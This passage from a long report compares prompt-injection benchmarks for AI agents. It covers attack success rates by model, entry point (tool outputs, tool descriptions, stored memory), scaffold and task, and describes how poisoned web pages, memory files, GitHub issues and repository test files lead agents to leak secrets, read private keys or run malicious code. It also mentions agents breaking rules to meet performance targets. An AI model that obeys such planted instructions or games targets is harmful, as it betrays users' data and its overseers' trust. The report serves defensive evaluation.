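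These results don't test the formula for repeated exposure, because the benchmark's standard attack plants the payload in one place. A longer run contains more harmless text, but not necessarily more payloads. In Rashidi's experiment, the agent was less likely to reach a payload placed later, so position mattered, but in the opposite direction to the usual worry about long tasks. To measure the effect of repeated exposure, a tester would have to vary the number of payloads while keeping the task the same.

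### Summaries and memory

In a long task, an agent often summarizes what it has read and works from the summary later. Wang tested whether payloads survive this step. Each payload contained a random token, and software logged whether the token appeared in a tool result (exposed), in a note written to memory (persisted), in the context of a second agent reading that note (relayed), and in an outgoing message (executed). The study covered 950 runs, including 256 without an attack.

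In one scenario, an agent reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to memory. A second agent, using the same model, reads the summary and sends a report. The first agent read the token in every run.

| Model | Runs in which the token entered memory | Runs in which it reached the outgoing message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
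| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The models differed only at the summary step. Once the token entered memory, it always reached the outgoing message. A test of only the second agent's behavior would have given both Claude models a perfect score, even though their second agents never saw the payload.

These groups are small. Eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 68%, and no successes in 20 runs are compatible with a rate as high as 16%. Wang also set the models to choose their most likely output each time, so repeated runs of one scenario may be nearly identical and provide less information than the same number of different tasks. Every task was to summarize a document and email the result. The token is also an imperfect marker, because a summary could drop it but keep the attacker's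 instruction.

Exposure was universal only in the text scenarios, where the tasks sent the agent straight to the poisoned source. When Wang moved the payload into a PDF, GPT-5-mini never opened the file, so exposure and successful attacks were both zero, but it also completed none of the user's tasks.

Wang suggests that Claude's protection works when the model writes to memory but not when it reads from it. In a follow-up, GPT-4o-mini wrote the poisoned note and Claude Haiku read it, and Haiku obeyed in two of three runs. But Haiku had obeyed none of 20 payloads that Wang had placed directly in memory. The wording of GPT-4o-mini's note may have made the difference, or it may have been chance. With only three runs, the idea that a safe model protects memory only as a writer remains a hypothesis. (The entry point mattered for other models too, most of all for DeepSeek's.)

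Stored payloads can also outlast the task in which an agent first reads them. Gadgil and colleagues studied this with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which keep instructions and notes in text files. Some of these files load automatically at the start of each session. The researchers planted payloads directly in the files because their early attempts to make the agents copy outside text into memory had mostly failed. Their results therefore describe what happens once a payload is in memory, for instance because a user copied a settings file from a public website.

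Each sequence had three sessions: one that could trigger the attack, an unrelated one, and another that could trigger it. In every trial, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to add the code that reads the private key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. In another attack, the payload was an instruction to recommend a particular credit card. Opus never obeyed it, warned the user about it, and suggested deleting it, but the payload survived in nine of ten sequences. GPT-5.2 sometimes obeyed the instruction about the private key, but that payload never survived to the end of a sequence.

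A payload that fails in one session but stays in memory may succeed in any later session that loads it. *AgentCanary* (2026) similarly notes that an attacker who poisons a shared web page or document once may affect several agents. The user may also switch to a weaker model, perhaps to save money. In single-session tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the instruction about the private key 80% of the time, so a file that is harmless with Opus could become dangerous after the switch.

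A simple calculation shows how much deletion matters. Suppose that in each session the model obeys a stored payload with probability p, and that when it refuses, it deletes the payload with probability q. If nobody else removes the payload and these probabilities stay constant, the chance that the model eventually obeys is:

P(eventually obeys) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a model keeps encountering an injected payload until it either obeys it or deletes it. A model that obeys 2% of the time but deletes the payload after only 10% of refusals will eventually obey with probability 17%. One that obeys 5% of the time but deletes it after 90% of refusals will do so with probability 5.5%. A model-level test that scores only the next action would rank the first model as safer, because it doesn't measure what happens to the payload after a refusal. A model that never deletes the payload will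 eventually obey it, even if the chance of obeying each time is tiny. Automatic deletion also carries risks, since a model could mistakenly remove instructions that the user wanted.

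## Do models keep their order when the attack enters by another route?

Most published scores measure how a model responds to payloads in tool outputs, such as web pages and emails. But whoever supplies a tool can also put payloads in its description. When researchers tested models against both, almost half of all pairs of models did not keep their order. A buyer who picks the model with the best score on tool outputs therefore can't assume that it will also do comparatively well against payloads in descriptions.

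### The same payload in two places

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, by Syed Nazmus Sakib and colleagues, compared 13 models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks. The agent had access to a tool that the attacker controlled. The team added the payload to the text the tool returned in one condition and to the tool's description in the other. The payload was identical byte for byte, and the user's task, the attacker's goal, the scaffold and the rule for scoring success also stayed the same. The payload said that the tool would silently corrupt its output unless the assistant first completed a certain step, which was the attacker's goal.

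The team then counted pairwise inversions. Two models, a and b, form an inversion if a is safer than b at one entry point and b is safer than a at the other:

[r_output(a) − r_output(b)] × [r_description(a) − r_description(b)] < 0

Here r is a model's average attack success rate over the four suites. Thirteen models form 78 pairs. Identical rankings would give no inversions, and unrelated rankings would give about 39.

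Sakib and colleagues found 35, or 44.9% of the pairs. They give two 95% confidence intervals for this share, 39.7% to 52.6% in the main text and 33.3% to 57.7% in an appendix, where they resample the pairs of models. Both intervals include 50%, so the data are compatible with two unrelated rankings. In the individual suites, the share ranged from 38.5% in travel to 57.7% in workspace.

| Model | Success through tool outputs | Success through descriptions | Rank on outputs (1 = safest) | Rank on descriptions |
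|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 2 | 13 |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 12 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | 13 | 12 |

A buyer would strongly prefer Gemini-3-Flash to GPT-4.1 based only on the results for tool outputs, but would prefer GPT-4.1 based only on the results for descriptions. Neither entry point was more dangerous for every model. On average across all 13 models, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through outputs and 31.5% through descriptions.

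In 18 of the 35 inversions, the two models were more than 10 percentage points apart at both entry points. Some of the others involve models with nearly equal scores and could be chance. Differences in the number of test cases don't explain the inversions. Eight models ran on 175 combinations of user task and attacker goal and the other five on 403, but 16 of the 38 pairs with equal numbers of combinations (42%) also changed order.

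Two models account for a large share of the inversions: Gemini-3-Flash is in 11, and GPT-5.4 is in another five. Without them, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (35%) still change order. That is fewer than if the rankings were unrelated, but a ranking from one route is a poor basis for choosing between two models when attacks enter by another.

### What a score on tool outputs misses

The ranking can be unstable even when most of the scores are nearly right. To measure how much risk a test of outputs alone would miss, the team took the higher of a model's two rates in each suite and subtracted its rate for outputs. The average difference was 9.1 points, but the median was 1.4.

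The average is higher than the median because Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for about four-fifths of the total. Without them, the average falls to 2.1 points, and some of that may be chance, since the larger of two noisy measurements tends to be too high. Five models have a difference of zero because outputs were their weaker entry point in every suite. The median model, GPT-4o, has a difference of 1.4 points, which comes from two extra successes in 35 attempts on the travel tasks.

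For most of these models, a test of outputs would therefore have given a fair estimate of the worse rate. The two exceptions were the models that looked safest. Only they averaged below 10% on outputs, and both were far above 10% on descriptions. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through outputs, which would normally rule out a success rate above about 0.7% for attacks of that kind. The same payload succeeded in 18% to 41% of attempts through descriptions, depending on the suite. A company that needs to keep the success rate below a limit can't rely on a long run of failed attacks through a single entry point.

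GPT-5.4's perfect score could partly reflect which tools it used. A model reads every tool description before acting, but it reads a tool's output only after calling the tool. Sakib and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the agent never called the attacker's tool, so their comparison combines the chance that the payload reaches the model with the chance that the model obeys it.

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by counting only runs in which the agent had read the payload. They moved a fixed payload between 36 places in coding, tool-use and office tasks, and also tried tool descriptions in the coding tasks. When the attacker wanted a copy of the system's account file, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 100% of the time if it was in a tool description, 17% if it was in the project's README file and 5% if it was in a data file. For six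 of the seven attacker goals, the rate for tool descriptions was at least 67%. GPT-5.4's weakness to instructions in tool descriptions therefore does not depend on whether it calls a particular tool.

### Can a tester predict the weaker entry point?

If a model has the same weak entry point in every application, a company could look it up instead of testing both entry points. Sakib and colleagues checked this by setting aside one suite at a time. For each model, they found the weaker entry point on the other three suites and used it to attack the fourth. It was also the weaker one on that suite in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%, 95% confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%).

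That is modestly better than the much simpler rule of always picking tool outputs, which would have been right in 34 cases (65%) if ties count as correct for both methods. Seven models had the same weaker entry point in all four suites, so the prediction was always right for them. It was wrong every time for Qwen3-32B, which was more vulnerable through descriptions in banking and workspace and through outputs in the other two suites.

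Attacks through the predicted entry point succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for attacks through outputs and 46.5% for attacks through whichever entry point was actually weaker. The gain over outputs was 6.6 points, but the confidence interval is wide (−1.5 to 18.2) because the resampling used only 13 models.

The prediction did not hold for new model families. When the team chose the entry point using only results from other developers' models, attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time, less often than when they always went through outputs. Even models from the same developer can differ, as GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable through outputs in every suite and GPT-5.4 through descriptions. Testing five combinations of task and goal directly at both entry points, then using whichever worked better for the rest, raised the success rate to 44.1%.

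Which entry point a model is weaker to may also change outside AgentDojo. The team built four simple scenarios, such as redirecting a payment, and ran four models on them with payloads in descriptions and in outputs. Gemini-3-Flash was again weaker to descriptions and GPT-4.1 to outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been weaker to outputs in all four AgentDojo suites, followed 25% of payloads in outputs and 75% in descriptions. The four models' order on descriptions was the exact reverse of their order on outputs. Each model had only 20 runs per entry point, and many repeated the same scenario, so these results are a warning and not a reliable estimate.

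### Other models and other entry points

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), found a similar pattern in ten models, most of them different from Sakib's. The agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 48.9% of the time through tool descriptions, but 0.3% of the time when a tool's response impersonated the user and 1.3% when it contained a fake error message. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates in the same order were 2.6%, 91.8% and 64.9%.

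The published rates also let us compare the effect of changing the entry point with that of changing the wording. Of the 45 pairs of models, 28 change order between descriptions and one kind of response, and 25 between descriptions and the other. Only nine change order between the two kinds of response. This suggests that the entry point affected the ranking more than the wording did. However, the comparisons with descriptions also involve a change in wording, because the payloads in descriptions were bare instructions, while those in responses came with a cover story.

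A model's resistance can also differ sharply between stored memory and tool output. In the runs that tracked a random token, Wang found that DeepSeek Chat obeyed none of 24 payloads from stored memory but all eight from tool output. The two Claude models obeyed no payloads at either entry point, and GPT-4o-mini obeyed all of them at both. DeepSeek Chat would therefore have tied with the Claude models in a test that used only memory, and with GPT-4o-mini in one that used only tool output.

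The samples are small, but the 95% intervals for DeepSeek's two rates (0% to 14% and 68% to 100%) are far apart, and the memory result held in three batches of runs over 17 days. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live tool results. The two scenarios also used different tools, so the cause is uncertain.

Models sometimes keep their order when the entry point changes. Guo and colleagues report attack success rates for seven models on coding tasks, where the payload was in a file, and on office tasks, where it was in a message, wiki page, code review or issue ticket. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were at or below 2.6% on both kinds of task, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was above 65% on both. Only two of the 21 pairs of models changed order, and both involved models with rates close to zero.

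One possible explanation is that files and messages are both material an agent reads during its work, while a tool description is closer to an instruction about how to work. Guo and colleagues report tool-description results only for GPT-5.4, so we can't tell from their data whether the other models would keep their order there. Their payload was also an old template that many newer models ignore. An attacker they trained against GPT-4o succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three standard templates placed in the same locations never succeeded.

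Even when the overall ranking of models is stable, their vulnerability can vary with the kind of tool output. In the same study, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to attacks through web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was most vulnerable to attacks through shared documents and calendar entries. GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file.

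### Defenses that cover one entry point

A defense can also look effective because the tester attacked only the entry point that the defense protects. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defenses on three models in the banking suite. One repeats the user's request, one puts markers around tool outputs (spotlighting), and one filters the list of tools before the model sees it.

| Defense | Success through tool outputs | Success through descriptions | User tasks completed without an attack |
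|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut successful attacks through tool outputs by more than 40% but did not help against attacks through tool descriptions. The tool filter stopped every attack, probably because an agent that can't see the attacker's tool can't read its description or call it. But the filter also removed tools the agent needed, and the agent completed less than half as many of the user's tasks. The filter might do worse against a payload in the output of a tool the task requires, such as the one that opens the vendor checklist.

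Wang describes other defenses that check the wrong place. A filter that checks what the agent writes to memory misses a payload that was already there when the session began, and a detector that inspects the agent's outgoing requests misses one that arrives in a tool's result. Attackers don't need to adapt to such a defense, because an ordinary payload can enter by a route it doesn't check.

Results from *INFUSE* suggest that a filter's training matters too. On tasks and attacks chosen because the agents were especially vulnerable to them, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defense. The agents read the payloads in files and terminal output, and two classifiers designed to screen chat conversations lowered the success rate only to about 44%. Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands lowered it to 14.3%, although one model then completed noticeably fewer of the user's tasks.

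### One payload and two entry points

Sakib and colleagues used the same payload in each location, so they can attribute the differences to location, but their main results depend on one style of attack. The payload is labeled a "pre-execution requirement", which fits a tool description, read before the model uses the tool, better than a tool output, which arrives afterward. A payload written for outputs might have produced a different ranking.

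The team partly checked this by removing pieces of the payload, such as its urgent tone or its justification. Attacks through descriptions still succeeded 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 42% for the full payload and 22% for the bare instruction, so no single phrase was essential. However, the team ran these tests only on models already weak to descriptions, and did not try unrelated kinds of payload at both entry points. They also found that models differed more in which attacker goals they carried out than in which entry point they were weak to.

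Reusing a payload written for one route to test another can badly understate the danger. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) put InjecAgent's payloads, which were designed for tool outputs, into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these payloads succeeded 0.1% of the time, while payloads written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. An attacker who can edit descriptions would presumably write payloads for them.

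Changing only the wording of an attack can also change the order of models. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested documents written to make an agent save the attacker's text to its memory. GPT-4o saved the text in all 40 runs when the document looked like a technical proposal, but in none of 40 when it looked like a compliance memo. GPT-5.1 saved it in none of 40 runs with the proposal and 19 of 40 with the memo. A ranking based on one payload may therefore miss a model's worst weakness, even if the payload is tested at two entry points.

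Many attackers can't edit a tool description. Someone who sends an email or changes the vendor checklist controls only what a tool returns. To control a description, an attacker usually has to supply the tool, for example by publishing a malicious MCP server and waiting for someone to install it. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that attacks through tools and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a task) succeeded more often than attacks through ordinary data, so attackers who can get a tool installed have good reason to attack that way.

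As with the invented models X and Y, the better choice depends on who supplies the tools. On Sakib's figures, a company that writes its own tools would do much better with Gemini-3-Flash (8.8%) than with GPT-4.1 (54.9%). A company that installs tools from strangers would do better with GPT-4.1, because the higher of Gemini-3-Flash's two rates is 74.6%. If attackers did not adapt, GPT-4.1 would be the better choice under the earlier reweighting formula once more than about 40% of attacks came through tool descriptions.

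## How much changes when the same model runs in a different agent?

Buyers often run a model in a different scaffold from the one it was tested in. In four studies, researchers kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, and the overall attack success rate changed by 0 to 22 percentage points. It is less clear whether the safest model in one scaffold is also the safest in another, because few researchers have tested several models in several scaffolds.

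### Main effects and interactions

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against model A and 30% against model B in one scaffold. A company wants to use a second scaffold, where it has tested only A and attacks succeeded 20% of the time. The table shows two made-up success rates for B in the second scaffold.

| Model | First scaffold | Second scaffold, same effect on both models | Second scaffold, different effects |
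|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 15% |

If the second scaffold adds ten points to every model's rate, it has only a main effect. The company can then predict B's rate from the three it knows (30% + 20% − 10% = 40%), and A is safer in both scaffolds. If the scaffold's effect depends on the model, statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as the difference between the two effects:

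interaction = [r(B, second) − r(B, first)] − [r(A, second) − r(A, first)]

In the last column, the interaction is −25 points, larger than the 20-point gap between the models, so B becomes the safer one. An interaction smaller than the gap would still have made the prediction of B's rate wrong, but A would have remained safer. A main effect of any size doesn't change which model is safer.

Measuring how model and scaffold interact requires testing at least two models in the same two scaffolds. Most of the studies below test only some of these combinations.

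### Personal assistants

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that can read a user's files and email, browse the web and run code. Its main scaffold was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. The benchmark has 120 cases, each a conversation of up to 64 turns in which the agent encounters a payload in a skill file, an email or a web page. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully completes the harmful action, and the score for each case is the majority result of three trials.

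| Model and scaffold | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

Sonnet 4.6's overall rate varied by 8.6 points across the three scaffolds, while overall rates in OpenClaw varied by 35 points across models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 between the extremes. Gemini was the runner-up in OpenClaw at 55.0%, and Sonnet 4.6 did better than that even in its worst scaffold. But the team ran only Sonnet 4.6 in the other two scaffolds, so nobody knows how Gemini would have done there.

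The most dangerous entry point also varied by scaffold. It was skill files in OpenClaw and email in Nanobot, and the two tied in NemoClaw. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and framework together, but their data support this only weakly. The percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw fit 24 cases per entry point, not the 40 used in OpenClaw, although the paper's total number of runs implies 40. With 24 cases, email would have led skill files in Nanobot by only 15 successful attacks to 12. A rough test that treats the cases as independent gives p ≈ 0.2 for the change in the most dangerous entry point, and about the same for the overall rise in attack success rate from 40.0% to 48.6%.

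NemoClaw's result is surprising at first because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside an NVIDIA sandbox that restricts network and file access. The benchmark counts many attacks as successful when the agent writes a secret into a draft email or report. A network restriction doesn't prevent that, which may explain the result.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger scaffold effect. The researchers ran Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a cloud service that the model's developer built on OpenClaw. Attacks that try to spread to other computers on the network succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw. For attacks that try to bring in outside tools and resources, the rates were 14.29% and 57.14%. The model also mattered. Within OpenClaw, attempts to steal data succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5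 and never with GPT-5.4-Mini.

The percentages for spreading to other computers are consistent with one success in 12 cases and eight in 12, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01). However, Wang and colleagues chose these two of the benchmark's 13 categories to illustrate the contrast. They attribute the gap to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive controls, but they didn't test either explanation. Many of the cases also seem to be harmful requests made directly to the agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about text planted in a web page or email.

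### Coding agents

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) found almost no sign that the scaffold protects against prompt injection. They tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with their deployed guardrails in place. They hid malicious instructions, such as one to install a fabricated software package, in GitHub issues (the bug reports and requests that developers hand to coding agents) and in material attached to them. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalog of attacks, reports that 696 variants tested in six combinations of agent and model succeeded in 2,776 of 4,176 runs (66.5%).

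The study's abstract attributes rejections almost entirely to the models rather than the agent frameworks. A blog post about the study, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), lists rates for five of the six combinations. Subtracting those five combinations' successes from the overall total leaves 512, or 73.6%, for the sixth, which is presumably GPT-5.4 in Cursor.

| Model | In Cursor | In its developer's own agent |
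|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% | 84.8% (Codex Desktop) |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% (calculated) | 73.6% (Codex Desktop) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% | 41.1% (Claude Code) |

If these figures are right, the scaffold had no effect on the rate, and a model-level ranking would have held in both agents. But the match is suspiciously close, since two batches of 696 independent runs of the same agent would usually differ by a percentage point or two. Perhaps each model responds to a given type of attack in nearly the same way every time, which is plausible because the 696 variants come from only six original issues in two repositories. Or the blog post may have listed each model's average across its two agents, in which case the real rates could differ between agents.

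The finding about rejections doesn't depend on that table, but it doesn't rule out the scaffold's influence. The scaffold supplies much of the model's context, so it can still affect whether the model refuses.

Across several agents, Sonnet 4.6 seems to refuse openly destructive actions but accept requests that look like ordinary work. According to the blog post, it refused every attempt to plant a hidden script or exhaust the computer's resources, yet installed the fabricated packages 83.3% of the time. In OpenClaw, Wei and colleagues found that it never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, but leaked data into its documents in 65% of the cases designed to cause this. Each zero rate in OpenClaw is based on only about 15 cases, so the true rates could be as high as 20%. Even so, a buyer might learn more from this pattern than from any of the overall rates.

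The scaffold mattered far more in a third benchmark. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 real software repositories and had agents do routine tasks in them. The agents could take any action without asking for approval.

| Model and scaffold | Attack success rate | Runs in which the agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 22.6% (145 of 641) | 10.5% |
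| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.0% (147 of 640) | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 7.7% (49 of 636) | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 6.6% (40 of 610) | 8.5% |

GPT-5.4 in OpenCode does about as well as Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but in Codex its attack success rate is more than three times as high as Sonnet's. Someone who saw only the Codex result would probably attribute that gap to the models. The table has no results for Sonnet 4.6 in Codex or OpenCode, so it can't show how much of Sonnet's low rate is due to the model.

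GPT-5.4 warned users less often in OpenCode than in Codex, so it wasn't more alert there. It may have done less work in OpenCode, where it completed 20.6% of the users' tasks by one of the paper's measures, compared with 36.8% in Codex. That measure is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 64.3% for the same Codex condition.

### Predicting a combination nobody has tested

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for every combination of its models and scaffolds, although the two "models" are DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic that reviews each proposed action, and the self-evolving one adds a memory of skills that the agent refines as it works. Each rate covers 200 tasks under five types of attack, with simulated tools and another language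 model as the main judge.

| Scaffold | No defense, without reasoning | No defense, with reasoning | Safety policy in the prompt, without reasoning | Safety policy in the prompt, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.2% | 56.2% | 38.7% | 42.6% |
| Multi-agent | 39.4% | 45.2% | 29.2% | 35.5% |
| Self-evolving | 60.9% | 61.6% | 53.0% | 48.4% |

These numbers allow a small test of the prediction method described above. In ReAct, reasoning raises the undefended rate by 7.0 points. If it added the same amount everywhere, the undefended rate with reasoning would be 46.4% in the multi-agent scaffold and 67.9% in the self-evolving one. The actual rates were 45.2% and 61.6%, so the predictions were too high by 1.2 and 6.3 points. This should be an easy case because it compares two modes of one model. Models from different developers could differ more in how they respond to a scaffold.

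Without a defense, the non-reasoning version was safer in all three scaffolds. The safety policy reversed that order in the self-evolving scaffold, where it helped the reasoning version more. The reversed gap is 4.6 points (p ≈ 0.04 if the attacks are independent), which could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. It still illustrates how adding even a paragraph of safety text can make which version is safer depend on the scaffold.

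Part of the critic's benefit comes from the agent leaving more tasks unfinished. Without a defense or reasoning, the multi-agent scaffold gave a meaningful response in 86.5% of tasks, compared with about 95% for the other two scaffolds. But it also safely completed the largest share of attacked tasks, 48.1%, so unfinished tasks don't explain all of the benefit.

### Why the studies disagree

It helps to put the effect of changing the scaffold next to the effect of changing the model in the same study.

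| Study | Largest difference between scaffolds, same model | Largest difference between models, same scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8.6 points (Sonnet 4.6) | 35.0 points (models from five developers) |
| Singh and colleagues | 0 points, if the blog's table is right | 43.7 points (GPT-5.3 Codex and Sonnet 4.6) |
| Zhu and colleagues | 14.9 points (GPT-5.4) | 0.4 points (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) |
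| Lin and colleagues, no defense | 21.5 points (DeepSeek without reasoning) | 7.0 points (DeepSeek with and without reasoning) |

The model appears decisive in studies that compared models from different developers, while the scaffold appears decisive in studies that compared closely related models. The results also depend on which scaffolds were compared. NemoClaw is a version of OpenClaw, and Nanobot has similar tools, while the scaffolds that Lin and colleagues compared differ in whether they have a critic or a lasting memory. These studies therefore don't establish whether models or scaffolds matter more in general. A company choosing between Claude and GPT for one agent has a different question from one that has settled on GPT-5.4 and is choosing between Codex and OpenCode.

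Permissions may also be one reason the scaffolds produced similar results. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, every agent could do whatever its model requested. In Singh's experiments, according to the blog post, the agent frameworks stopped none of the 1,400 runs that failed. Scaffolds like these can change what the model reads and how long it works, but they don't block its actions. A company that moves a model into a scaffold with a working permission check should expect a larger drop than these comparisons suggest.

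The two coding studies disagree with each other, so a general difference between coding agents and personal assistants explains the results poorly. Differences in what the attacks require may explain more. In Singh's benchmark, the malicious instruction is usually in the issue the user has asked the agent to handle, so the agent reads it at once and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys. In Zhu's, the payload is code that steals a file when it runs. The agent doesn't have to obey an instruction, but it must run the poisoned file, and whether it does depends on how many commands it tries. A scaffold may therefore change how often an agent reaches a payload more than how often its model obeys. Nobody has yet tested this by running both kinds of attack in the same set of scaffolds.

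### What the user asks for

The agent's task can matter as much as its scaffold. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in Codex on four kinds of task, with about 480 runs of each and no repeated attempts.

| Task | Attack success rate | Runs in which the agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
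| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The highest rate is 5.3 times the lowest (4.5 in the paper's abstract). The payload was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so its location can't explain the difference between running tests and fixing a bug. An agent fixing a bug may never run the poisoned test, whereas the user explicitly asks for the tests to be run in the other task. Running the tests was the riskiest task in all four combinations of model and scaffold. For GPT-5.4, running the tests in OpenCode, the safer scaffold, was riskier than fixing a bug in Codex (13.1% compared with 4.4%, in runs without added skills or rules).

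The task also changed how the agent treated what it read. In one repository, when asked to install the project, the agent noticed a suspicious command in a configuration file and warned the user. When asked to run the tests, it read the poisoned test file, assumed it was part of the test setup, and kept fixing errors and rerunning it.

Some attacks succeeded even though the model never saw the payload. In the runs without added skills or rules, the agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of test-running tasks, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. Runs in which the agent read the file therefore account for 37.1 percentage points of the 44.7% success rate. The other 7.6 points, about one success in six, must come from runs in which the agent executed the file without reading it. Tests that put a payload into a model's context cannot measure this risk.

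The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very terse requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, apparently because the agent did less. In one example, the agent made 52 tool calls after a normal request but 37 after a terse one, when it stopped before reaching the poisoned tests. Adding security rules to a set of ordinary skill files raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came too late to stop the payload.

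Attack success also depends on what the agent has read earlier. On eight finance cases, Wei and colleagues found that attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0% of the time in ten-turn conversations and 77.5% in 64-turn ones. The rate for GPT-5.1 rose from 75.0% to 95.0%, so Sonnet 4.6 remained the less vulnerable of the two. In a separate test on eight cases, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when the agent's workspace used coworkers' names, and 19 when the team replaced those names with job titles. A model-level test with a short, anonymous context might therefore make a model look safer than it will be during a long session in a real inbox.

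### The same model in different products

Anthropic's system cards show how much one model's results can vary between the settings Anthropic sells it in. The table adds a coding result to the VentureBeat figures given earlier.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Up to 200 | None | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | None | 17.8% |
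| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Rate per attempt | None | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% |

Without safeguards, and with the same number of attempts in each setting, attackers never broke Opus 4.6 in coding but broke it in most of the graphical scenarios. The settings differ in their tasks, payloads, attacker goals and scaffolds, so the scaffold alone does not explain the gap. Attacks can also succeed in coding. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tasks without probes.

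Safeguards cut the attack success rate by a factor of 63 in the browser tests of Opus 4.8, where nothing else changed. In the earlier tests of Claude for Chrome, they cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, a factor of about six. A buyer therefore can't estimate a product's rate by dividing a model-only score by a standard number. On these figures, Opus 4.5 is safer than Opus 4.8 without safeguards but less safe with them, though the tests were months apart and may have used different attacks and different versions of the safeguards.

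## Do published benchmarks agree, and can their numbers be trusted?

A company that can't test models in its own agent might look for one that does well on several public benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance. But only two of the four benchmarks test prompt injection. One of those barely separated the models, and a key score on the other conflicts with another team's result.

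### Twelve models on four benchmarks

The two injection benchmarks are AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when the user asks for them directly, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. Li and colleagues ran each model on 50 cases from AgentHarm, 50 from InjecAgent and up to 250 from AgentDojo, and used ODCV-Bench's published scores. Higher numbers in the table mean less safe behavior.

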